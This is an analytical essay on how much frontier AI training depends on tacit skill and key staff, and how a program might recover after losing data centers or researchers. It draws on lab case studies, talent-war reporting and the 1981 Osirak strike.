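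Silent data corruption is harder still to see. A faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and training continues. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), researchers introduced such errors on purpose. Some caused small spikes in the loss that looked exactly like ordinary ones. Sudden jumps in certain values inside the model were a much stronger sign of an error. In *TrainSDC* (2026), automatic checks caught 71% of the errors introduced into one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. The checks caught more than three quarters of the errors that affected 100,000 numbers at once, but fewer than half of those that affected ten. They are an example of skill turned into software, but a team that relied on them would still miss many of the smaller faults.

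OpenAI's staff still watched many graphs, which one of them compared to "reading tea leaves". When asked how often something that looked really bad turned out to be fine, a colleague said about half the time, and added that a lower figure would mean they were not looking closely enough. A designer might fail to put in a textbook how much suspicion is useful, but this kind of judgment is also easy to overrate, since the experts' first impression was wrong in about half of these cases.

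### One bug, from symptom to fix

Hugging Face's most expensive problem with SmolLM3 shows how judgement and records work together. Once the storage and data faults were gone, the team trained the model for two days on 384 chips. The loss was falling, test scores were improving, and the logs showed no sign of trouble. But at about one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, the engineers compared the scores with those of their previous model, SmolLM2, at the same point in its training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, despite having nearly twice as many parameters and a better mixture of data.

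They could make this comparison only because they had saved versions of SmolLM2 from different stages of its training. They had already tested every change to the model's design and data, so they turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits one model across several chips. SmolLM2 had fitted on a single chip, but SmolLM3 had to be split across two. The small trials of SmolLM3 had also used the split, but nobody had checked it separately because the results seemed reasonable.

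The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model (SmolLM2's size) twice with SmolLM3's settings, once split across two chips and once whole. The split version had a higher loss throughout and did worse on the tests. When the engineers compared the weights, they found that both chips had started from the same random seed. A chip uses its seed to generate the model's random starting weights, so the two chips produced related weights when they should have been independent. The model still learned, so its loss curve looked healthy, but it learned less efficiently.

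The fix was to add each chip's number to the seed, after which the split and whole versions matched. The investigation took less than a day from when the team noticed the gap. The engineers decided to restart the main run because they expected the flawed one to produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

Anyone can now read the corrected code, and the playbook advises other teams to test early and to ask the makers of comparable models for intermediate versions. If SmolLM3's whole team had left the day before the comparison, their successors would have had the files they needed to find the bug, but they might not have thought to look. Scores were rising, and only someone who expected them to rise faster would have had a reason to stop.

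Experience did not help the GPT-4.5 team find one bug. The training run crashed rarely, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, so the crashes were easy to dismiss. When the staff voted on possible causes, the true one got the fewest votes. It was an error in a simple summation in PyTorch, the widely used public software for building AI models. OpenAI mostly used faster specialised routines and relied on PyTorch's own only in rare cases, so it was using code that few others reached. Someone found the error by reading through unlikely paths in the code, and fixing it also removed several problems whose symptoms had seemed unrelated. This took persistence with a rare crash and patient reading, which newcomers can manage too, and perhaps AI agents.

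### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, engineers first train it on examples of good answers and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Public software exists for these stages too, and Hugging Face advises using it because the common reinforcement learning methods are notoriously tricky to write correctly and a tiny arithmetic mistake can waste days of compute.

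Mistakes in this part of the work are also easy to miss. When Hugging Face's staff talked to an early version of SmolLM3, they found that it ignored instructions to adopt a character, such as a pirate. A bug had deleted the system message, which sets out how the assistant should behave, from every training example. The model's test scores had looked fine, and they did not change when the team fixed the bug. The team concluded that someone should always talk to the model, even when its scores are good. That rule is easy to write down, but it still depends on a person noticing that an answer is odd.

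There is little written advice for companies training the most capable models. Most teams can start with examples from a stronger model, but a company with the strongest model has none to learn from. DeepSeek therefore went straight to reinforcement learning with R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Hugging Face explains this choice briefly in its guide, then says that anyone working at that level probably isn't reading it.

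The tests used to judge a model may be private. OpenAI staff said their best measure of a pretrained model was how well it predicted the company's internal code, which they knew was not on the internet and so could not have been in the training data. A backup would preserve the code. Outsiders could easily understand the method, but they could not repeat the measurement without the code.

### Re-creating an old result and reaching a new one

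According to the same discussion, GPT-4.5 took about two years and, in one participant's words, hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", while retraining GPT-4 had become much more manageable thanks to experience and better systems. Hugging Face similarly estimates that a team with enough compute probably needs only two or three people to pretrain an open model like Llama 3 today. When it organised the BLOOM project to build an open model the size of GPT-3, dozens of contributors worked for a year on the software, the data and other preparations.

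So the number of people needed to reach a fixed result falls quickly. This is partly because engineers turn what they learn into code, so the next team does not have to know it, and partly because everyone knows the result is possible and roughly how to get there. Neither estimate shows whether outsiders could do it, though. OpenAI's staff were estimating what OpenAI could do with its own software and experienced engineers, and Hugging Face's two or three people would presumably have trained models before.

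If a copy of the weights survives an attack, a program gains little from being able to repeat its old work easily. It then needs its staff mostly to build the next model. OpenAI needed hundreds of people to build GPT-4.5, and it started the training run with problems still unsolved.

The staff also improved the run while it was going. At one stage their status tracker showed a finishing date about two years away, and that date moved closer as they fixed faults. A team that could only follow the existing instructions might have been stuck with the slower run or given up on it.

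But whether a result is new depends on what the rest of the world has done in the meantime. If a damaged program spends two years rebuilding its data centers while its rivals continue, they may have already trained a model like the one it wanted to train. The program would be further behind, but its next step would be easier because others had already done it. It would not have this advantage if the attack had halted every leading program.

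### Learning from the documents alone

The clearest test of whether the skill is tacit would be Collins's test, which would give the documents to capable people who have never trained a large model, keep them away from those who have, and see whether they succeed. Nobody seems to have run it. The open projects come closest, and their results are mixed.

*Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that a single researcher kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter run going all summer while mostly working on other projects. The run started from a published design in the style of Llama 3 and used public software and cloud machines that could be taken away at short notice. It seems to be weaker evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears, because it needed several corrections, including a switch of architecture partway through.

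But this researcher had experience and help beyond what was written down. Marin had already trained a smaller model, and its retrospective on that model acknowledged that the team did not fully know the best recipe when it started. When the spikes appeared in the larger run, the team asked people it trusted, and some answered privately. Collins's laser builders had also relied on personal contacts.

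Hugging Face, which has done as much as anyone to write the skill down, still describes training models as "learning-by-doing". It thinks a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. A program that cannot train at all for a year or two would presumably fall behind for the same reason.

The program could still teach replacements while it waits. Training SmolLM3 took 384 chips for about a month, and a program that had lost its largest sites might still have that many. With the playbooks and a few hundred chips, newcomers could learn to choose data, run trials, recognise spikes and find bugs like the one with the random seeds. They could not learn this way how to train across several clusters, or how tens of thousands of new chips behave in their first weeks. Only people who have worked at that scale could teach them that, and some of what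 they taught would be out of date when the new site opened.

### Why open models are only months behind

Another way to judge how easily know-how spreads is by how quickly other companies catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025, and a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

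Spending on compute does not fully explain how the companies behind these models got to the front. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about eleven times as much training compute, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. A company that comes that close within six months on a fraction of the compute must have good engineers, a good training recipe, or help from another developer's model.

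Distillation, the last of these, may explain a good deal. A company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities without its makers having to discover how to produce them. Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* mentions Google's complaints that other companies do this to build cheaper copies. Fast Company Middle East quotes Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, who puts the gap at three to six months and links its narrowing to how much progress now comes from further training after a model's release.

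Leaks could also shorten the lag. An employee who changes jobs takes experience along. An employee who copies files, or a spy who steals them, takes the recipe itself. Open publication, as with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's design, is legitimate and has a similar effect. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes.

If the skill is widely shared, a program damaged in an attack could hire replacements. If the recipe spread through leaked files, a backup could preserve it. If the followers depend on distilling the leader's models, they may be poor at reaching anything new, and they would lose access to those models when the leader's data centers went down.

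The four-month figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which companies cannot easily train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open models have only recently become good enough for much paid work. They contrast the latest ones, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, with DeepSeek's R1, which in their view nobody used for anything economically valuable. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

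*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure a follower's lag. The usual figure is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to match the leader's present ability. It depends on the follower's future compute and talent, so it is much harder to estimate, but it is the relevant one for a damaged program.

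The followers also had staff and working data centers throughout. Their record suggests that an experienced team with enough compute can match a result within months of someone else achieving it, at least when it can learn from the leader's models. This is encouraging for a program that keeps its researchers and replaces its machines, but it is little evidence of how a program would fare if it recovered its machines and had to find new people to run them.

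## How many people hold the know-how, and what happens when they leave

A program that had chips but no experienced researchers would have to recruit some, and how long that took would depend on how many there are. The best-known estimates of that number are small. Journalists gathered them in the spring and summer of 2025, while technology companies were bidding for each other's staff.

### Where the small numbers come from

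In May 2025, eight people told Reuters how many elite researchers they thought AI companies were competing for. Their estimates ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand (as carried by Gulf Times). The next month Fortune (2025), citing several industry insiders, reported that fewer than 1,000 research scientists worldwide were qualified to build the most advanced language models. Neither report explains how its sources arrived at their numbers.

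*Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*, a Wall Street Journal article published at the end of June 2025 and syndicated by Dow Jones, reported that chief executives and investors were courting a few dozen researchers. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was discussing hundreds of candidates with two colleagues and planned a team of roughly 50. These figures describe one company's recruiting. Anyone who cites the article for the claim that a few hundred people hold the critical knowledge is probably treating Meta's list of candidates as a count of everyone who has that knowledge.

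In the same article, an unnamed researcher used the phrase "tribal knowledge" for what the smartest few in the field have built up. The article describes this knowledge as almost impossible to replicate. Law in Action's blog post *Can AI Do That?* reprinted the passage under a heading that calls the knowledge impossible to copy, without the "almost". The article gives no example of the knowledge, but it explains how some of it might spread. Researchers at rival companies know each other well and discuss new papers together, looking for clues to the next advance. A company that lost the researchers who had this knowledge might therefore hire people who had taken part in the same conversations.

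Recruiters and researchers benefit when employers believe that very few people can do the job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had an incentive to say that many people could in August 2025, because Meta was trying to hire his staff. He guessed that many thousands of people, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands, were capable of this kind of work (Fortune, 2025). Less than two years earlier, he had written admiringly of researchers who were 10,000 times as effective as an average engineer.

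Altman's guess and the insiders' estimates could both be right, because he was counting people who could do the work if a company found them, while the insiders were mostly counting people who had already done it. Reuters found some support for the wider count: Anthropic had been hiring theoretical physicists, and other companies had taken people from quantum computing. The researchers on Meta's list were usually in their twenties and thirties, so they can't have needed decades of practice, as some crafts require, although most had a doctorate from a very selective university.

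High pay is another sign that the know-how is scarce, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Reuters reported packages of more than $10 million a year for top OpenAI researchers and offers of $20 million at Google DeepMind, when top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $540,000 in salary and shares. But Meta planned to spend around $70 billion on AI in 2025, and paying fifty people $100 million each, more than most of its recruits received, would have cost $5 billion, about 7% of that. A company with so much hardware can profitably pay a fortune to someone who uses it slightly better than the next candidate, even if that candidate could also train a good model.

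### Headcounts and author lists

Company headcounts are much larger than any of the insiders' estimates. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000. According to Fortune's summary of the report (2026), the new staff would mostly work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Palazzolo's chart of the company's leadership, *OpenAI*, updated in July, still gives roughly 4,500.

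Most of these people do not train models. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, describes a research laboratory of 500 people, about one employee in nine, with about 300 projects.

Anthropic's headcount has to be worked out from its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months, and total revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the twelve months include those nine, then

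*$33 billion ÷ $6.6 million = 5,000*

and the company had at least 5,000 employees on average, since the earlier months would add revenue. If research took the same share of staff there as at OpenAI, the two companies would have about a thousand researchers between them. That would equal the insiders' highest estimate for the whole world. Many of those researchers presumably work on matters other than training the next large model, so the comparison doesn't refute the insiders. It does make "a few dozen" hard to believe, unless the phrase refers only to stars.

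Author lists get closer to the people who built a model. The most detailed study concerns DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the researchers behind the company's first five major papers. The Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, published Zegart and Johnston's update in June. Two more papers had appeared, and the number of authors had risen from 223 to 356 in a year, even though the update used a stricter rule for whom to include.

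A core of 31 people, about one author in eleven, appears on all seven papers. The core was the same size a year earlier. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so if the rules for the core did not change, these are the same 31 people.

The core was also experienced. The 2025 study found that its members averaged over 1,500 citations, which contradicted the popular story that novices had built DeepSeek's models. Citations are an imperfect measure of skill, though. The core's median rose from roughly 700 to 1,200 within a year, and Zegart and Johnston attributed part of the rise to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's work.

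The study gives better evidence about where the skill came from. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations are known, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Evidently, people outside the American companies' circle of friends could learn enough to help train a strong model. Only 10 of the 31 core authors had such careers, so experience abroad may have mattered more in that group. Most of the authors who moved between countries ended up in China, which fits Collins's finding that difficult techniques travel with people.

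An author list is also an imperfect measure of expertise. It depends on whom the company chooses to credit, and a listed author may have contributed only one experiment. Someone named on every paper may have done the same narrow job each time.

### People who know a part and people who see the whole

Headcounts and the insiders' estimates differ partly because training a model takes both specialists and people who understand the whole process. One engineer may know how to keep thousands of chips running, and another how to judge a mixture of training text. A much smaller group knows enough about all the parts to decide which changes go into the main run, and to guess which part is at fault when the model performs worse than expected.

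Zuckerberg wanted a laboratory with only the smaller group in it. In an interview with the newsletter Sources, published with its *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he said he was looking for the smallest team that could "fit the whole thing in their heads at once", and that few people could do this. The Hans India's *Mark Zuckerberg Calls Meta's Superintelligence Lab a "Group Science Project"* reports that he put the number at 50 to 100 people and thought a project doesn't need "many, many hundreds".

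This gives a rough way to reconstruct the claim about a few hundred people. Five leading companies with 50 to 100 such people each would have 250 to 500. The dozen or so American laboratories that Arnold counted would have 600 to 1,200, which is close to the insiders' upper estimate. But Zuckerberg was describing the team he wanted, and nobody has tested whether every member of such a team understands the whole system. OpenAI works differently. According to the interview with its chief research officer, he ranks the 300 projects and decides which get compute. Someone in that role must understand how the results fit together but could not repeat all the experiments.

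The difference matters when people leave. Suppose, to simplify, that each member of staff leaves with probability *f*, independently of the others, and that *k* people have a certain skill. The probability that the laboratory loses the skill altogether is

*fᵏ*

When staff leave, the number of people who have each skill matters more than the total number of experts. If half the staff leave, a skill that only one person has is lost half the time, a skill that five people share is lost about 3% of the time, and one that 31 people share is almost never lost. A laboratory with a hundred specialised skills would therefore lose about fifty of them if one person held each skill, and about three if five people did.

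In practice people do not leave independently. The Journal reported that some of the researchers Meta approached were offering to join as a group, and people who work together probably have the same skills. A laboratory could lose every member of one team while most of its staff stayed.

Specialists should also be easier to replace, because other companies employ people who do similar work, whereas no other employer teaches how one laboratory's code, data and past experiments fit together. But a laboratory that kept only the people with this overall knowledge would also be in trouble. British scientists found after 1946 that a general understanding of the bomb could not replace experience of making its parts.

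### How long a new team needs

Meta is the clearest recent case of a company rebuilding its frontier program when it already had the money and chips. Its Llama 4 model disappointed in April 2025, and some of its researchers removed the project from their online profiles. In June, Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under the former head of Scale AI. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* lists eleven researchers initially recruited from other companies, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

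The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026). Meta says it spent nine of those months rebuilding its pretraining software, with changes to the model's architecture, optimization and choice of data. Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. It scored 42.5 on a test of abstract reasoning, against about 76 for its main rivals, but led on a test of medical questions. An improved version followed three months later.

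A team of experienced people needed less than a year to nearly catch up with the leading companies, starting from software that Meta thought it had to replace. This is encouraging for a program that loses its code but keeps its staff. But the team had advantages that a damaged program would lack. It had Meta's data centers, a very large budget, and many members who already worked at Meta. It could also hire from the leading companies, which a state might find impossible if those companies were in the rival's territory.

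Meta also claimed that its new methods used compute about ten times as efficiently as those behind Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from the previous year. Maverick was a weak standard of comparison, but even a much smaller gain would help a program short of chips.

Reorganising also had drawbacks. Fortune (2026) reported that staff felt whiplashed as Zuckerberg and the unit's new head rebuilt the team. In March 2026, before Muse Spark came out, Meta created a separate engineering organisation to work alongside the unit, which many observers saw as a hedge, according to Fortune (2026).

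Thinking Machines Lab had experienced people but not Meta's machines. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded the company and had recruited 20 OpenAI employees by the time she announced it in February 2025. Reuters put the team at about 60 that May, and the company raised about $2 billion in July. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that by mid-January 2026 it had released one product, Tinker, a tool that helps other people adapt existing open models. The company had not said when it would have a widely available model of its own.

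Kahn and Goldman suggest that new laboratories struggle to get enough chips because Nvidia, the main supplier, gives priority to the established companies, which buy in large volume. The case is an imperfect test of what experienced researchers can do without enough compute, because Thinking Machines may not have been trying to train a frontier model that year. A former OpenAI researcher also told Kahn and Goldman that the company's staff had been frustrated by unclear product plans. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had also released no model by then, but it had said that it might wait for a fundamental breakthrough.

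Kahn and Goldman contrast these companies with DeepSeek and Moonshot, young Chinese companies that produced competitive models without recruiting from the same pool of researchers. Having famous researchers seems neither necessary nor enough to produce competitive models, though learning from the leaders' models may also have helped the Chinese companies.

### What happened to laboratories that lost people

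OpenAI has lost many senior people and stayed near the front of the field. Its chief technology officer left in September 2024, and 20 employees followed her to Thinking Machines within months. In June 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a "one-sided talent war", with engineers moving from both companies to Anthropic. Meta hired seven people from OpenAI that same month. The 27 people who joined Thinking Machines and Meta equal about one in twenty of OpenAI's research staff at the end of 2025, though some may not have been researchers.

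OpenAI's models nevertheless remained among the strongest. GPT-5.4 was among the models ahead of Muse Spark in April 2026, and in June Fortune's AI editor still ranked OpenAI's models above Google's. A laboratory with 500 researchers can evidently lose dozens over two years and continue. OpenAI was also hiring throughout, and by January 2026 at least four of the people who had left for Thinking Machines were returning.

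The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites a person familiar with the company's research who thought OpenAI was now treating language models as an engineering problem and making large gains by scaling up compute, algorithms and data. If so, much of the company's know-how is probably in its software and shared among many engineers, and losing an original thinker does little immediate harm. But the same source thought this approach made it hard for people to do speculative research, so the harm might appear only later, when the company needed a new idea. OpenAI's chief research officer rejected the description and said foundational research still accounted for most of its compute.

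In June 2026, two of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers left within 48 hours, one for OpenAI and the other for Anthropic, and Google's shares fell by more than 5% on the next trading day. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, reports that DeepMind's leading models were by then often outside the top five in public rankings. It was also releasing new models less often than Anthropic. These problems existed before the two resignations, so the resignations can't have caused them.

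Current and former staff told Kahn that the organisation was bureaucratic and averse to risk. Those traits may lead an organisation both to produce weaker models and to lose its best people, without either problem causing the other. One of the two had spent much of his time on AI for biology, so his fame was a poor guide to how much the company's language models depended on him, whatever investors thought.

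SpaceXAI lost a larger group in a shorter time. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on its Grok models had left since February 2026, when the rocket company SpaceX acquired Grok's developer, xAI. All of xAI's co-founders except Elon Musk had also left. More than 50 people is as many as Zuckerberg thought a whole frontier project might need. But some of the 50 or more were laid off or fired, so the company had decided it could manage without them.

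The first models a lab releases after such an exodus are a poor test of its effects, because the people who left will have done part of the work on them. Meta's rebuild took nine months, and GPT-4.5 took about two years. If the departures harmed SpaceXAI, the damage would be clearest in models it designed afterward.

A small company is less able to absorb departures. Three members of Thinking Machines' founding team returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, and at least two more researchers left the same week. Another co-founder left later, the fourth to do so within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. One former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had seen a chance to disrupt the company's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing members of a founding team leave. The departures did harm whether or not anyone took unique knowledge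 with them.

Axios describes similar problems at the larger laboratories. Research depends on trust, knowledge of how the organisation works, and teams that stay together for a long time. Frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the remaining staff, and companies repeatedly pay to recruit from the same small group. Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Axios does not estimate how many months laboratories lose this way, and a laboratory can be badly disrupted and still release a model on time.

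### Why resignations are a poor model of an attack

All these laboratories lost people gradually, or lost one group while the rest stayed. The companies kept the code and the records of past experiments, and colleagues who had worked beside those who left could often take over. The people who left were also still alive and in touch. If researchers remain as friendly across companies as the Journal found, a former colleague can probably answer a harmless question by phone. Suddenly losing most of the staff would remove that help, so OpenAI's steady performance does not show that a program would survive such a loss.

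In one respect, resignations do more harm than deaths or retirements, because the person who leaves often joins a competitor. The seven researchers who left OpenAI for Meta brought experience that helped a rival catch up. Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

Meta's ten-month recovery and those at other companies also took place in a functioning industry, where a new team could rent chips, buy a stake in a supplier of training data, and hire people with recent experience with large training runs. After an attack on a country's main data centers, several companies might be competing for the same few machines.

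Destroying data centers could also lead researchers to resign. Axios reports that top researchers care a great deal about access to computing power, and Kahn and Goldman name a shortage of it among the likely reasons people left Thinking Machines. Similarly, the Journal explains that researchers who would once have become professors now work for technology companies because only those companies can supply the chips their experiments need.

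How much such resignations mattered would depend on where the researchers went. If a researcher moved from a bombed company to an undamaged one in the same country, the company would lose an employee, but the state would keep the expertise. If the only working data centers were abroad, the state would lose the expertise too, unless it could persuade its researchers to stay or stop them from travelling.

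## Attacks on facilities and on scientists from 1943 to 2020

A company whose researchers resign keeps its buildings and can often still telephone the people who left. The effects of sudden, deliberate losses have to be studied in weapons programs, which rival states have been attacking since the Second World War. Some of these attacks hit reactors and factories, and others hit the people who worked in them.

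Attacks on scientists have been much more common than attacks on facilities, numbering nearly a hundred. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts arguably only three strikes aimed specifically at a nuclear site: the Allied attacks on a Norwegian heavy water plant in 1942–43, Israel's strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and its strike on an alleged Syrian one in 2007. But scholars have studied the Iraqi strike most closely, and it also comes nearest to the situation of an AI program that loses its data centers and keeps its researchers.

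### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had begun operating. Iraq still had its scientists after the attack. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 because the regime suspected him of working with the opposition. Saddam Hussein brought him back to the nuclear program in September 1981 and later put him in charge of it.

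The program then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter's 2005 article *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Opponents of preventive strikes often quote the staff figures, for which Reiter cites Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear physicist. Hamza is a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in the 1990s, called him a "professional liar", and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated his experiences. Others, including a former CIA director, defended Hamza.

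Jafar is a better source, since he ran the program and should have known its size. A third physicist, Imad Khadduri, also remembered going "full speed ahead" with unlimited resources after the attack. So the program almost certainly grew a great deal, but the exact numbers are less reliable than people usually assume, because Reiter gives no dates for them and the 7,000 probably include many engineers and technicians.

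The nature of the program before the attack is less clear. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed until then. USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter thinks Iraq was already trying to get a bomb. He reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one, though Reiter's source is Hamza's memoir.

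In an assessment from August 1981, weeks after the strike, the US State Department judged that the bombing had set Iraq back "temporarily" by limiting its access to material and technical help, but might have heightened its interest in a bomb. The Independent quotes the assessment in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq had no schedule for the attack to delay, so the usual question of how long the delay lasted is badly posed. When Iraq would have had a bomb without the attack then depends on when, if ever, Saddam would have started a serious effort, and nobody can know that.

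### The plutonium that Osirak might have made

Supporters of the strike can fairly point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991, when a coalition led by the United States went to war with it and the program stopped. Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article Reiter calls the best defence of the strike, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which posed supply, scientific and engineering problems it could not solve. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees. She thinks the attack made Iraq take a harder and slower technical route.

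The importance of the lost route depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, and the estimates Reiter collects differ by a factor of 25. He notes that even the most sophisticated bomb design needs 5 kilograms, so the last column below divides 5 kilograms by the yearly output.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |
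| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett (2004) | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these. It thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq's uranium plant would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when the country would have enough material for one bomb. The following comparisons assume that the year was 1994 and that Osirak would have started running in 1982 without the strike. On the French estimate, Iraq would have had its plutonium in 1983, so the strike delayed it by 11 years. On the Congressional Research Service's estimate, Iraq would have had it between 1992 and 2012, so the strike delayed Iraq by two years at most and may have given it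 the material for a bomb up to 18 years sooner. Even Tamsett's figure implies a delay of about 12 years, less than the 15 that Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, once suggested as an upper limit.

These calculations leave out the inspectors, who are central to Reiter's case. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and international inspectors were to visit as often as every two weeks. Making plutonium in secret would also have used much more fuel than research did, and France, as the supplier, would have noticed and cut Iraq off. Hamza, whom both sides quote, conceded in the 2003 interview that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor", but he also said that without the attack Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990.

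Critics of this argument point out that Iraq kept inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian raid on the site. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. But Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until 1989, a difficulty Reiter mentions in his footnotes but does not discuss. After 1989, France's control of the fuel would have been the main safeguard.

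Reiter also argues that Iraq could not have had a working bomb by 1991, whichever material it used, because its scientists had not yet solved several problems of weapon design. Hamza's date of 1990 would have required a much smaller team to solve problems that the enlarged team had not solved by 1991. This is probably the strongest objection in the debate, because it doesn't depend on guesses about the reactor. It also counts against the claim that the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer, unless the extra staff were also making progress on design.

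Braut-Hegghammer writes in a policy brief for the Belfer Center that Iraq intended to use Osirak to develop the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor free of inspections, not to make plutonium for bombs. On this account, Israel destroyed a place where Iraqi scientists would have learned skills they did not yet have. AI researchers who lost their largest data center would likewise keep what they know but lose the chance to learn how to train the next model. They would, however, start with much more experience than Iraq's reactor physicists had.

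### Why 7,000 people did not produce a bomb

Iraq's nuclear program progressed slowly. It had 7,000 people and $10 billion and had been expanding for most of a decade, but by August 1990 it had only one working centrifuge. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed, and a useful plant needs hundreds or thousands. Iraq also had the equipment to make more and a plan to build 1,000 in secret.

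Some of the delay occurred because France declined to rebuild Osirak, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. In 1985 Iraq began work on a secret reactor of its own but abandoned the project three years later, at least partly because uranium enrichment was competing for the same resources. Tamsett counts this project as a harmful effect of the strike. Reiter replies that Iraq would probably not have begun it without the strike, that it never got beyond theoretical studies, and that it depended on parts salvaged from Osirak. The Duelfer report, a CIA review of Iraq's weapons programs published in 2004, concluded that losing the reactor and failing to replace it had "compelled" Iraq to pursue a more clandestine enrichment program by the mid-1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

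Iraq still had its scientists and plenty of money but could not buy another reactor, so its staff had to learn a different technology. An AI program that had to replace its chips with unfamiliar or inferior ones would have a similar problem.

Iraq itself caused much of the remaining delay. Scientists were afraid to admit failure, so unproductive projects went on for too long. The program lost years to inefficient, outdated enrichment methods, and the regime's obsession with security made things worse. Saddam's son-in-law did not intervene to start work on alternatives until late 1987. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer generalises from Iraq and Libya that personal dictatorships in weak states lack the institutions to manage a nuclear weapons program, even with foreign assistance.

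The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that much of the delay in nuclear programs comes from how governments manage their scientists. Jafar's imprisonment fits this argument, since Saddam deprived his own program of its best physicist for about two years, as an assassination might have. The Israeli strike prompted Saddam to release him.

If Hymans is right, a state that attacks a badly run program may get credit for delays that would have happened anyway. An attack may also frighten a government into reorganising its program and running it better than before. Iraq seems to have done this in part, since it gained a clear goal and a capable leader but kept the culture of fear.

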